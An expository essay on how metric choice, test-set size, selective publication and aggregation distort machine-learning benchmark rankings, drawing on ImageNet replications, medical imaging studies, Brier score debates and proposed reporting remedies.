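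Work also goes unpublished for reasons other than low scores. *Publication and related biases in health services research* describes a survey of people who evaluate health information systems, in which about half of the evaluations they reported had never appeared in international journals or proceedings. Only 19% of those asked replied, so the proportion is uncertain. Common reasons for not publishing included lack of time, limited scientific quality, legal or political obstacles, and the belief that nobody else would be interested. Counting unpublished classifiers would therefore overstate the effect of the metric unless one also knew why they were dropped.

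Reviewers have sometimes rejected a method that later did well. *Position* (2025), which proposes a conference track for refutations and critiques, mentions distributed Shampoo, a method for training neural networks. ICLR rejected the paper on it in 2021, and the method later won a track of AlgoPerf, a competition between training methods. This resembles the case of a good classifier going unpublished, but Shampoo is not a classifier, and the rejection may have had nothing to do with a metric. The rejection also didn't stop people from learning about the method and entering it in the competition.

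### One model at three thresholds

The example of A, B and C may exaggerate the loss, because all three could be the same model at different thresholds. Suppose researchers publish the model with A's threshold and an F1 of 0.667, and also release its score for every test case. A hospital that wants high recall can then get C, which no paper has mentioned, by lowering the threshold until the model finds 95 of the 100 positives, with 150 false alarms. The hospital would need its own labelled cases to check that the new threshold works for its patients, but it would need those for any published classifier.

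This reply also covers many comparisons between different models. If one model finds more positives than another at every false alarm rate, its ROC curve is above the other's everywhere. As long as each model uses the threshold that suits the metric, the first model will have the higher F-beta at every β and cause less total harm, whatever the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm. A benchmark that ranked the two by F1 would therefore pick the better model for every reader.

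The reply fails if authors publish only hard labels, the final yes-or-no predictions. From A's 60 true positives and 20 false alarms, a reader can calculate F2 or any weighted error total at that threshold, but not the results at a lower one. If nobody releases the scores or the model, readers can't recover C, just as they couldn't if it were a separate, unpublished model.

Releasing the scores doesn't help either when two models' ROC curves cross. Here are two invented models, each tested at two thresholds on the same 1,000 cases.

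| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms when it finds 60 of 100 positives | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms when it finds 95 of 100 positives | 400 | 150 |
| Best F1 at these thresholds | 0.667 | 0.551 |
| Best F2 at these thresholds | 0.625 | 0.736 |

Model 1 is better at picking out the obvious cases and Model 2 at finding the difficult ones. On a benchmark that ranks by F1, Model 1 wins easily and Model 2 may never be published. A hospital that lowers Model 1's threshold to find 95 positives gets 400 false alarms, whereas Model 2 would have produced 150. The extra 250 false alarms result from selecting by F1, and more information about Model 1 would not prevent them.

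No one knows how often this happens. Only four of the 74 segmentation models on the Tile came first anywhere, which suggests that it is rare. But all 74 had already passed the selection in their own field, so this count would miss any models like Model 2 that the selection had removed.

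## How much has this misled the field?

A benchmark can mislead people with inflated scores, a wrong ranking, or a correct ranking on a metric that doesn't suit their needs. For example, classifiers A, B and C from earlier have true F1 scores of 0.667, 0.640 and 0.551. If every group reports its luckiest run and gains 0.03, the scores are inflated but A still comes first. If only B's group does this, B's score of 0.670 wrongly puts it ahead of A. If every group reports honestly, the scores and ranking are right, but the ranking still steers a hospital that needs high recall towards A when C would serve it better.

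Each of these harms needs its own evidence. A ranking that holds on new data is more trustworthy, but the scores and the choice of metric could still be misleading.

### A second test set for ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years, and many had tuned their models on those images. To find out how much this had distorted the results, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took images from the original sources, reused the original instructions to annotators, and tested a wide range of published models on the new sets.

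| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

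Recht and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on a new test set, a drop they equate with about five years of progress. The models' ranking hardly changed, although first place went to a different model with almost the same accuracy as the previous leader.

The gaps between later and earlier models grew on the new CIFAR-10 images. Wide ResNet led VGG by 2.9 points on the old images and by 4.8 on the new ones. If years of tuning on the old test images had caused the drop in accuracy, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, and the gaps should have shrunk.

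Recht and colleagues think that most of the drop came from slightly harder images. Their annotators looked at grids of candidate images and picked those that belonged to a given class. In their main new ImageNet test set, an average of 73% of annotators picked each image, close to the 71% for the original images. When the researchers used the images that annotators picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set, instead of 11.8 points lower. This choice of images changed accuracy by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

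Harder images can also explain why the gaps grew. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Here s is the classifier's skill, μ and σ are the average and spread of the images' difficulty, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the new images are harder but equally varied, the value in the outer brackets falls by the same amount for every classifier. VGG's drop from 93.0% to 84.9% corresponds to a fall of about 0.44 in that value. The same fall would take PyramidNet from 98.4% to about 95.5%, which matches its score on the new images.

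On the newly collected ImageNet test set, accuracy fell by 0.36 on the probit scale for PNASNet and by 0.31 for AlexNet. Slight overfitting by later models or more varied images could explain the difference, which amounts to only about 1.5 percentage points of PNASNet's accuracy.

This experiment can't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by a similar amount. Recht and colleagues point out that testing for this probably requires new data from exactly the same distribution. Kaggle competitions come close to providing it because they use separate test data for the public leaderboard and the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

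### Why similar models overfit less

A classifier has overfitted a shared test set if it does better on the images in that set than on similar images. Choosing the best of many candidates can cause this only if the candidates differ in which images they get right.

Suppose two classifiers have true accuracies of 90% and 89.5% and are tested on 10,000 benchmark images. If their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them is right on about 18% of the images. The gap between their scores has a standard error of 0.43 percentage points, and the worse classifier scores higher about 12% of the time. If they make mostly the same mistakes, so that exactly one is right on only 4% of the images, the standard error is 0.20 points and the worse classifier scores higher 0.6% of the time.

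Shared mistakes also limit the gain from a long search. In the earlier example, they cut the expected gain from picking the best of twenty classifiers to a third. Blum and Hardt's attack on leaderboards worked so well because its random lists of labels were independent of one another. Ordinary research doesn't produce independent predictions, because researchers train their networks with similar algorithms on the same data and discard those that fit the training data badly.

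Recht and colleagues offer this as one possible reason why they found so little overfitting, and note that the convolutional networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10. Another possible reason is that researchers as a group, like the Ladder, respond only to clear improvements. The experiments by Recht and colleagues give little reason to prefer either explanation. Shared errors make comparisons more reliable only between similar models, so luck has more effect on how a new type of classifier ranks if it makes different mistakes.

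### Would another dataset have picked the same models?

A new test set with the same classes can't show whether a different benchmark would have led researchers to different models. To test that, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset of ImageNet's size (1,000 classes of 1,000 images each) but otherwise as different from it as possible. They avoided ImageNet's classes and used no human annotators. Instead, they chose web images automatically by how well their captions matched the definition of a class, which made the labels much noisier than ImageNet's.

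They trained nine well-known architectures, ranging from AlexNet to recent networks, from scratch on the new data. Because they knew which ranking to expect, they set the same tuning budget for every architecture in advance, so that they couldn't keep adjusting a model until it reached its expected rank.

The nine architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so on both datasets the best model was right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet. Each model's relative improvement over AlexNet was nearly the same on both datasets (slope 1.01, correlation 0.99).

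This is strong evidence that the major advances on ImageNet were not specific to its images. It is weaker evidence about the small gains that most papers report, because the nine architectures are milestones spread over a decade. Salaudeen and Hardt also chose them for their influence, so all nine had already succeeded on ImageNet. Architectures that researchers abandoned because of poor ImageNet scores might have done well on ImageNot, but the experiment didn't include any.

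### Hardt's qualified defence

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both ImageNot and the Ladder, uses these results to defend benchmarks in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He concedes that the usual criticisms are true. In his view, benchmarks shouldn't have worked, because machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet when statisticians recommended locking them away. He thinks they did work because rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores don't. He therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of a benchmark.

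Hardt doesn't extend this defence to benchmarks for large language models. Developers train these models on huge collections of web text, and outsiders don't know how much of the text each model was trained on resembles the test. A worse model may score higher because it was trained on more of this material. Many of these benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, which can make the order of the leading models depend on which other models are included.

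For example, a leaderboard might average each model's rank over three tasks. Model X beats model Y on two tasks and loses on the third, so X leads with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67. Then two weak models enter. Both rank behind X and Y on the first two tasks but finish between Y and X on the third. X is now fourth on that task and its average rank is 2.0, so Y takes the lead with the same 1.67 as before, although neither model has changed.

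In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* introduced Hardt as believing that AI benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". That view is compatible with his defence of ImageNet, which concerns rankings of models trained on the same data for a single task.

Hardt also argues that if progress in AI is real, benchmarks must in some sense have worked. That is fair, but the success of existing models can't show whether a different metric would have led to better ones.

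### An illusion of progress?

David Hand made a much more pessimistic case in 2006, before deep learning dominated image classification. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, he argued that simple classifiers typically do almost as well as sophisticated ones, and that the remaining difference may be smaller than the uncertainties that comparisons ignore. One of these is population drift, where the cases a classifier is used on gradually diverge from those it was trained on.

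Other statisticians and computer scientists replied to Hand. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that researchers often oversell new methods, but pointed out that an oversold method can still be important progress. Stine wrote in another *Comment* that he had expected someone with Hand's practical experience to offer a rich set of examples of complex models failing.

Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, added evidence for simple rules but noted an important exception to the argument about uncertainty. One can sometimes compare classifiers without knowing the class ratio or how harmful each kind of error is. For example, a hospital choosing among A, B and C can be sure that C does the least harm even if it knows only that a miss is between 6 and 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

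In *Rejoinder*, Hand agreed that there had been substantial advances but questioned whether they were as great in real-world problems as people often claimed.

For images, later results went against his claim about simple methods. When Recht and colleagues tested classifiers on ImageNet, the best method that predated convolutional networks scored 35.1%, compared with 82.9% for PNASNet. Their version of the older method scored well below its published results, but that can't account for most of the 48-point gap. Results on the new test set also show that a change in the data can lower accuracy by far more than the difference between two models and still leave the better one ahead, so uncertainty undermines a comparison only if it affects the two classifiers differently.

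### From ImageNet to practical tasks

Hand's doubts about practical problems have held up better. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt took 19 models trained on ImageNet and trained them further on six tasks with images collected for practical purposes. They tuned each model extensively on each task. For models with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the table shows how much the score on each task rose, on a scale from 0 to 100, for every 10 points of extra ImageNet accuracy.

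| Task | Metric | Gain per 10 ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | Macro F1 | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera traps | Accuracy | 1.1 |
| Melanoma | ROC AUC | 0.5 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | Accuracy | 0.2 |
| Eye disease in diabetics | Weighted kappa | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | Accuracy | 0.0 |

On four of the six tasks, better ImageNet models brought little or no improvement. Most models already scored above 99% on the satellite task, so there was almost no room to improve. The eye disease task did have room. Its metric, weighted kappa, measures agreement with doctors' grades and penalises large disagreements more. Stronger variation in the colours and shapes of the training images raised that score by about 3 points, far more than a newer architecture did.

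These slopes are uncertain because they come from models within a fairly narrow range of ImageNet accuracy. Over the full range, which includes AlexNet, the trend was clearly upward on most tasks. Early progress on ImageNet therefore seems to have helped with practical problems more than later progress did.

The result is compatible with ImageNot, because ImageNot's images come from the web, as ImageNet's do. Fang and colleagues also confirmed that better ImageNet models do better on CIFAR-10. They suggest that web images share features that medical scans and camera-trap photographs lack. The ImageNet ranking can therefore be correct for web images but of little help to a doctor choosing a model.

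Faulty labels also made late progress on ImageNet harder to interpret. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels and compared models' accuracy on the old and new ones. The two accuracies were closely related among the weaker half of the models, but less so among the best. Several models already agreed with the new labels better than the original labels did. This resembles the earlier example of extremal Goodhart, where a classifier could improve its score only by copying annotators' mistakes.

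### Outperformance claims in medical imaging

The stable rankings on ImageNet depend on large test sets, which many fields don't have. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues examined papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The median gap in accuracy between the top two methods was 1 point, and the median test set had 500 images.

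For 43 classification papers that gave enough detail, the researchers estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. The calculation depends on the images that exactly one of the two methods gets right:

x₁ = n · (accuracy of first − share both get right)

x₂ = n · (accuracy of second − share both get right)

Here n is the number of test images. The calculation starts from a prior that favours neither method and gives the probability that the second method would do better on unlimited data. This probability is close to 50% when x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal. Papers rarely report the share of images that both methods classify correctly, so the researchers estimated it by running five architectures on 12 other medical tasks, and found a median of 67%.

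The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the papers and above 30% in 58%. This probability can never exceed 50%, because the first method did score higher. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that between 19% and 38% of the 43 claims were false.

The assumption about shared successes probably makes some of these probabilities too high. Suppose two methods score 90% and 89% on 500 images. They must both be right on at least 79% of the images, so the median of 67% is impossible. In such cases, Christodoulou and colleagues used the nearest possible value, here 79%, which means the two methods never fail on the same image. Only the first method is then right on 55 images and only the second on 50, which gives a 31% probability of a false claim. If the methods shared 45 mistakes, those counts would fall to 10 and 5, and the probability to about 10.5%.

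Even then the claim would miss the 5% standard, so the finding that most papers offered too little evidence seems more robust than the finding that 58% were above 30%. Christodoulou and colleagues also repeated the analysis with lower and higher shares of joint successes, and found that their conclusions held. Their estimates may be too low, because the formula accounts for chance in the choice of test images but not for authors who try many versions of their method or tune it more than its rivals.

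### Why some fields fare worse than others

Test-set size probably explains much of the difference between ImageNet and medical imaging. If one classifier is right and the other wrong on 15% of the images, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 1.7 points on a test set of 500 images and 0.17 points on the 50,000 that ImageNet researchers usually use. A one-point lead could therefore easily be noise in a typical medical paper, but it is far too large to be noise on ImageNet. Christodoulou and colleagues calculated that showing a one-point gain in accuracy requires a test set at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images.

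The number of competitors matters less than the size of the test set. By the earlier calculation for equally good classifiers, going from 20 attempts to 100 raises the expected inflation of the best score by about a third, while making the test set a hundred times smaller raises it tenfold. A crowded field may even correct some errors faster, because other groups soon try to build on a winning method and may notice if it doesn't work.

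When a disease is rare, a small test set contains few cases for measuring recall. If 5% of 500 patients have the disease, recall depends on only 25 people. Detecting one more of them raises recall by 4 points, and if a classifier's true recall is 80%, its measured recall has a standard error of 8 points.

More test data can't help when the metric doesn't reflect how harmful different errors are. Counting all mistakes equally is reasonable on ImageNet, where confusing two breeds of dog harms nobody. But missing a melanoma is much worse than a false alarm. Accuracy ignores this difference, and a larger test set would only measure accuracy more precisely. A flaw in how the metric is calculated can be just as hard to fix with more data. In anomaly detection, for example, random guesses scored highest because of how point adjustment counted detections. Clinical researchers also have round ROC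 AUC values to aim for, and published results cluster just above them.

### Rankings that share a metric

Most of the reassuring studies compare rankings by the same metric. Recht and colleagues compared accuracy on old and new images, and Salaudeen and Hardt compared accuracy on two datasets. In a Kaggle competition, the public and final rankings use the same metric. None of these comparisons could reveal a model that would have won on a different metric.

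*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that model rankings on ImageNet are largely consistent across top-1, top-5 and multilabel accuracy, but that finer comparisons are more sensitive to the choice of metric. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the official label is among the model's five guesses, and multilabel accuracy allows for images with several valid labels. One would expect the three metrics to agree fairly well, since they all measure how often a model names what is in the picture and none accounts for how harmful each mistake is.

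Only 8.8% of the images in the melanoma task were positive, so a classifier that called every image harmless would be 91.2% accurate. The organisers chose ROC AUC because of this imbalance. Fang and colleagues found that better ImageNet models barely improved ROC AUC. When they measured accuracy instead, the models' order on melanoma followed their order on ImageNet more closely. A researcher who checked only accuracy would therefore have concluded that progress on ImageNet carried over to melanoma better than it did by ROC AUC.

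## Which changes to evaluation and publishing reduce the distortion?

Fang and colleagues could rank the melanoma models by both ROC AUC and accuracy because they had run the models themselves. Readers of a paper that reports one number per classifier can't do that. Authors could fix this with little effort by releasing each classifier's prediction for every test case. Other remedies change the metric, limit what authors can choose after seeing their results, or change which results journals and conferences accept. The arguments for these remedies are mostly stronger than the evidence that they work.

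### Releasing every prediction

Here are the scores that two invented classifiers, P and Q, give to the same ten test cases.

| | Four positive cases | Six negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Q | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.5, classifiers P and Q each find three of the four positives with one false alarm, so they have identical confusion matrices and an F1 of 0.75. At a threshold of 0.45, Q finds the fourth positive without another false alarm, but P has to flag all ten cases to find it. Q's ROC AUC is 0.92 and P's is 0.75, a difference that neither F1 nor the confusion matrix at 0.5 shows.

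Each further level of detail allows more comparisons.

| What authors release | What readers can calculate |
|---|---|
| F1 | The ranking by F1 |
| The four counts | Any F-beta, accuracy or weighted error total, at the authors' threshold |
| The predicted class of each case | Also which mistakes two classifiers share, results for subgroups, and new results if someone corrects the labels |
| The score of each case | Also results at any threshold, ROC AUC and PR AUC |

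When one classifier leads another by a small margin, the number of mistakes they share matters for judging that lead. Christodoulou and colleagues had to estimate this number from other experiments, but they could have counted the shared mistakes if they had had each classifier's predictions for every image.

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) called for authors to release the result for every test case. They cited a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. One of their examples is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, a difference that readers could not see from the overall accuracy.

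Released results have also exposed faults in benchmarks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. One of its tests, bAbI Task 15, is meant to measure simple deduction, with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. The researchers grouped the questions by which models answered them correctly. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Models' scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animal they tend to name.

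Researchers can also use the same archive to find bad questions. If models that do well on the rest of a test tend to get one question wrong, the official answer to that question may be wrong. Removing such questions would reduce the extremal Goodhart effect that wrong labels cause.

This is good evidence that auditors can use the data, but not that authors who must release predictions choose their metrics or thresholds more honestly. Releasing predictions also doesn't reveal unreported runs, because a group can publish every prediction from its luckiest run and none from the others.

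Some recent work makes predictions easier to release or adds the code that scores them. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) defines a common file format that links overall scores to a record for each test case. *Can Event Detectors Leave the Broadcast Camera?* (2026), on detecting events in tennis videos, comes with the predictions behind every row of its results and a program that recalculates the scores. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) proposes that authors submit result files and evaluation code with the paper so that reviewers can check the metrics. That check would catch a wrong formula, such as the other version of macro F1. *Reproducibility and Geometric Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2024) includes a checklist for people who repeat others' experiments and notes that published predictions let them apply more metrics.

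Burnell and colleagues note that authors may withhold data because cleaning and documenting it takes work, and because they fear that others will find flaws or publish a follow-up first. A more serious objection is that public test cases can end up in the training data of later models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* answers that organisers can withhold some cases, check who gets access, or publish after a delay. A delay seems sensible for an active competition, since participants could otherwise tune their models to the released labels.

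### Judging a classifier over a range of thresholds

Released scores let a hospital choose its own threshold, but a benchmark still has to rank classifiers for users whose thresholds are unknown. If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold corresponds to a judgement about harm. A doctor who treats every patient with a risk of at least t is in effect judging a miss to be (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, which is 19 times at a threshold of 5% and nine times at 10%.

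Medical statisticians use this to calculate net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold t, so readers can look up the net benefit at the thresholds they consider reasonable.

Suppose two of ten patients are ill. A narrow model gives one ill patient a risk of 0.90 and everyone else 0.02. A broad model gives 0.40 to both ill patients and three healthy ones, and 0.02 to the other five. These are points on the two models' decision curves, with treating everyone for comparison.

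| Threshold | Narrow model | Broad model | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.100 | 0.184 | 0.158 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.000 |
| 30% | 0.100 | 0.071 | −0.143 |

The broad model is better at thresholds below 25% and the narrow one above that. At 5% and 10%, the narrow model is worse than treating everyone.

The Brier score gives a leaderboard the single number it needs to rank classifiers. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Lower scores are better.

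Narrow: (0.10² + 0.98² + 8 · 0.02²) / 10 = 0.097

Broad: (2 · 0.60² + 3 · 0.40² + 5 · 0.02²) / 10 = 0.120

The narrow model wins. If a false alarm at threshold t has a loss of t and a miss has a loss of 1 − t, the Brier score is twice the average loss per patient over all thresholds from 0 to 1. It therefore includes thresholds such as 70%, which nobody would use for a dangerous but easily treated disease.

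Flores and colleagues derived a clipped Brier score that covers only thresholds between a and b. It raises any score below a to a and lowers any score above b to b, then compares the result with that of a perfect classifier clipped in the same way:

clipped Brier = [average (y − clipped score)² − average (y − clipped y)²] / (b − a)

Here y is the outcome. With thresholds from 5% to 20%, every 0.90 and 0.40 becomes 0.20, and every 0.02 becomes 0.05. The first average is then 0.15625 for the narrow model and 0.14125 for the broad one. The second average is 0.130 for both.

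Narrow: (0.15625 − 0.130) / 0.15 = 0.175

Broad: (0.14125 − 0.130) / 0.15 = 0.075

Now the broad model wins. One can check this directly, because at every threshold in the range the narrow model misses one patient and the broad model raises three false alarms. The average threshold is 12.5%, so the miss costs 0.875 and the three false alarms cost 0.375 in total, the same ratio of seven to three. (Like the ordinary Brier score, the clipped one is twice the average cost per patient. Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two, but it doesn't affect rankings.)

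### The dispute over the Brier score

Flores and colleagues were responding to a criticism of the ordinary Brier score. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) considered surgeons who need to know whether a cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing healthy nodes does relatively little harm. Assel and colleagues compared two tests at a prevalence of 20%.

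| | Specific test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 95% |
| Share of negatives it gets right | 95% | 50% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.140 | 0.410 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.098 | 0.169 |

The specific test gets a much better Brier score, although it misses half of the patients whose cancer has spread. These Brier scores treat each test result as a probability of 0 or 1. If the probability is instead the actual share of patients with that result whose cancer has spread, the gap narrows, but the specific test still scores better, at 0.117 against 0.139. Assel and colleagues concluded that people should evaluate tests by net benefit.

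Flores and colleagues accept that the ordinary Brier score gives weight to irrelevant thresholds, but they would keep the score and restrict, or clip, its range of thresholds. When they repeated the 2017 comparison, rankings by the clipped score closely followed those by net benefit at a 5% threshold. They also tested four models of breast cancer risk. Experts' suggested thresholds for offering the preventive drug tamoxifen run from 1.66% to 3%. A model adjusted for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others) but the best clipped score over that range (0.000545 against 0.000662).

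This answers the criticism if people can agree on a range. The breast cancer result is weaker evidence, because Flores and colleagues had adjusted the winning model for the same thresholds they then used to judge it. The result shows that the clipped score rewards what it was designed to reward, but not that doctors who used the score would make better choices for their patients.

Brier scores from different datasets are not comparable. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives an example in which a model predicts every patient's true risk perfectly. If every patient has a 50% risk, the model's expected Brier score is 0.25. If half the patients have a risk of 0 and half a risk of 1, its score is 0, although the prevalence is 50% in both cases. A leaderboard that compared teams' Brier scores on patients from different hospitals could therefore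 reflect differences between the patients rather than the models. Hoessly also warns that a low Brier score doesn't prove that the predicted probabilities are accurate.

Authors could manipulate the range of thresholds, as they can β, because both are metric settings. In the ten-patient example, a group that had built the narrow model could do so just by choosing thresholds from 30% to 40%. But a range is easier to justify in advance than β, because a doctor can say at what risk a biopsy is worthwhile. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, show why β is harder to set in advance. For doctors who would do a biopsy at a 10% risk, F3 ranked four invented tests correctly at a prevalence of 20%, but ranked the wrong test first at 12.5%.

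The F-score is becoming more common in medical research, although TRIPOD-AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, recommends net benefit. According to Assel and Vickers, a PubMed search for the F-score finds fewer than 100 papers from 2013 and nearly 3,000 from 2023. The Brier score was rare in the 2024 conference papers that Flores and colleagues surveyed.

### Several metrics don't add up to one ranking

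Benchmark organisers could report several metrics instead of relying on one. This makes trade-offs visible, as in the results for A, B and C, but readers will usually want to know which classifier is best overall, and there may be no good answer.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark with many tasks as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. In the paper's example, nine tasks rank three models. Model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five, so each model loses to another on most tasks. If the benchmark counts pairwise wins, models 1 and 2 tie with ten each. Adding a fourth model that never beats model 2 but beats model 1 on three tasks breaks the tie. Model 2 then has 19 wins and model 1 has 16, though neither model has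 changed.

No cleverer way of counting can always avoid such problems. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting from around 1950, implies that with at least three tasks and three models, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- No single task decides the whole ranking.
- If every task prefers one model to another, so does the final ranking.
- The order of two models doesn't depend on which other models are entered.
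- The method works for every possible set of task rankings.

The theorem also applies if the voters are metrics instead of tasks. It doesn't cover benchmarks that average scores, but these have a related weakness. Suppose model X leads Y by 10 points on one task and trails by 6 on another, so X is 2 points ahead on average. If someone replaces half the first task's labels with random ones, X's expected lead there shrinks to 5 points. X is still better on that task, but Y now has the higher average.

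Zhang and Hardt measured how much such changes could alter real rankings. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they searched for the mixture of label noise that changed the ranking most. For eleven that count wins, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the most disruptive set of weaker models to add. Benchmarks with greater diversity, meaning more disagreement among their tasks about the ranking, tended to be less stable. The correlation between diversity and the change in ranking (Kendall's distance) was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that count wins.

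| Benchmark | Diversity (0 to 1) | Largest move by one model, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 0.86 |

These are worst cases, in which the noise could leave as little as 1% of a task's labels intact. When at least half of every task's labels had to stay intact, a model on OpenLLM could still move by 45% of the maximum.

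Adding varied tasks or metrics to a combined ranking therefore makes the ranking more dependent on arbitrary choices. It is better to report the metrics side by side and let readers decide, which is also the purpose of the Tile, the map of metrics that Halin and colleagues used. But reporting more metrics also gives authors more to choose from when they pick a favourable one for the abstract. Allouah and Duchi found that showing scores for separate tasks also makes a leaderboard easier to attack.

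### Deciding before the results are in

Fixing the metric in advance prevents authors from choosing a favourable one afterwards. The best available measurement of this remedy comes from Nießl and colleagues, who found that fixing the metric and the datasets usually left much less room to change the ranking. They measured how much freedom authors lose, but not how authors behave.

A metric fixed in advance is also a known target, and it may be a bad one, as F2 was in the aneurysm challenge. The organisers could have found the problem beforehand by scoring a few hypothetical classifiers at the expected prevalence, including one that labelled every aneurysm as ruptured.

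Reviewers of a registered report judge the question and the whole method, including the metric, before there are any results. A group that wanted to build a classifier like C could register F2 as its metric, explain why misses are serious, and publish even if the F1 turned out to be low. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* applies the idea to AI and cites the psychology study in which registered reports had far fewer positive results than standard papers.

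It isn't clear how much of that difference would carry over to machine learning. Psychologists usually register a study before collecting data, and collecting data takes time and leaves a record. On a public benchmark, a group could run the experiment in an afternoon, see that it works and register it the next day. Registration would be more convincing if organisers released the test data only afterwards. The evidence from machine learning is little more than the one registered study in the SMOTE review, which found no advantage over simple baselines.

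### Counting the attempts

Registration is impractical for exploratory work, where researchers don't know in advance what they will try. They could still report how many versions they tested, so that readers could estimate how much luck had added to the best score.

But readers can't correct a score for luck using the number of attempts alone. If the classifiers share most of their mistakes, luck raises the score much less, and readers would correct it too much. Burnell and colleagues recommend releasing results for each run and each split of the data separately. Readers could then see how much the runs varied and use their average.

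Research groups have an incentive not to disclose how many attempts they made, because a group that admits to 20 looks worse than one that made 20 and reports one. It is also unclear whether adjusting a learning rate and checking the score again counts as an attempt. Automatic records would help. In tests by Luo and colleagues, an auditor found more faults when it had logs and code than when it had only the paper. Picard, Nießl and colleagues, and Singh and colleagues measured how much selection can raise a score or a rank, but they did not measure whether disclosure reduces that effect.

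### Hidden labels and outside evaluators

Hidden test labels make it harder to tune on the test set, and the Ladder leaderboard algorithm limits what people can learn from repeated submissions. It is uncertain how much these measures help ordinary classifier research. Kaggle competitions showed little overfitting, but so did ImageNet and CIFAR-10, whose test images were public. Hidden labels protect better against deliberate attacks and leaked answers than against overfitting in ordinary research, which may have been a small problem already. They also don't correct a metric that rewards the wrong classifier.

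The case for holding back test questions is stronger for language models, which may have seen a public test during training. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) recommend that benchmark developers keep some questions back and check for contamination. They cite GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because models scored significantly lower on new questions of the same kind. A held-out set also becomes less reliable if developers keep receiving scores on it, so organisers have to limit its use or replace it.

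Outside evaluators address a different problem, authors' bias towards their own methods. In a neutral comparison, the people running the tests developed none of the methods and ideally know them all equally well. The survey by Buchka and colleagues, which comes closest to measuring the effect, found that newer methods won about 30 percentage points less often in later comparisons by outsiders than in the papers that introduced them. The survey was small and its methods were not classifiers, but a gap that large is hard to explain without some bias in the original papers.

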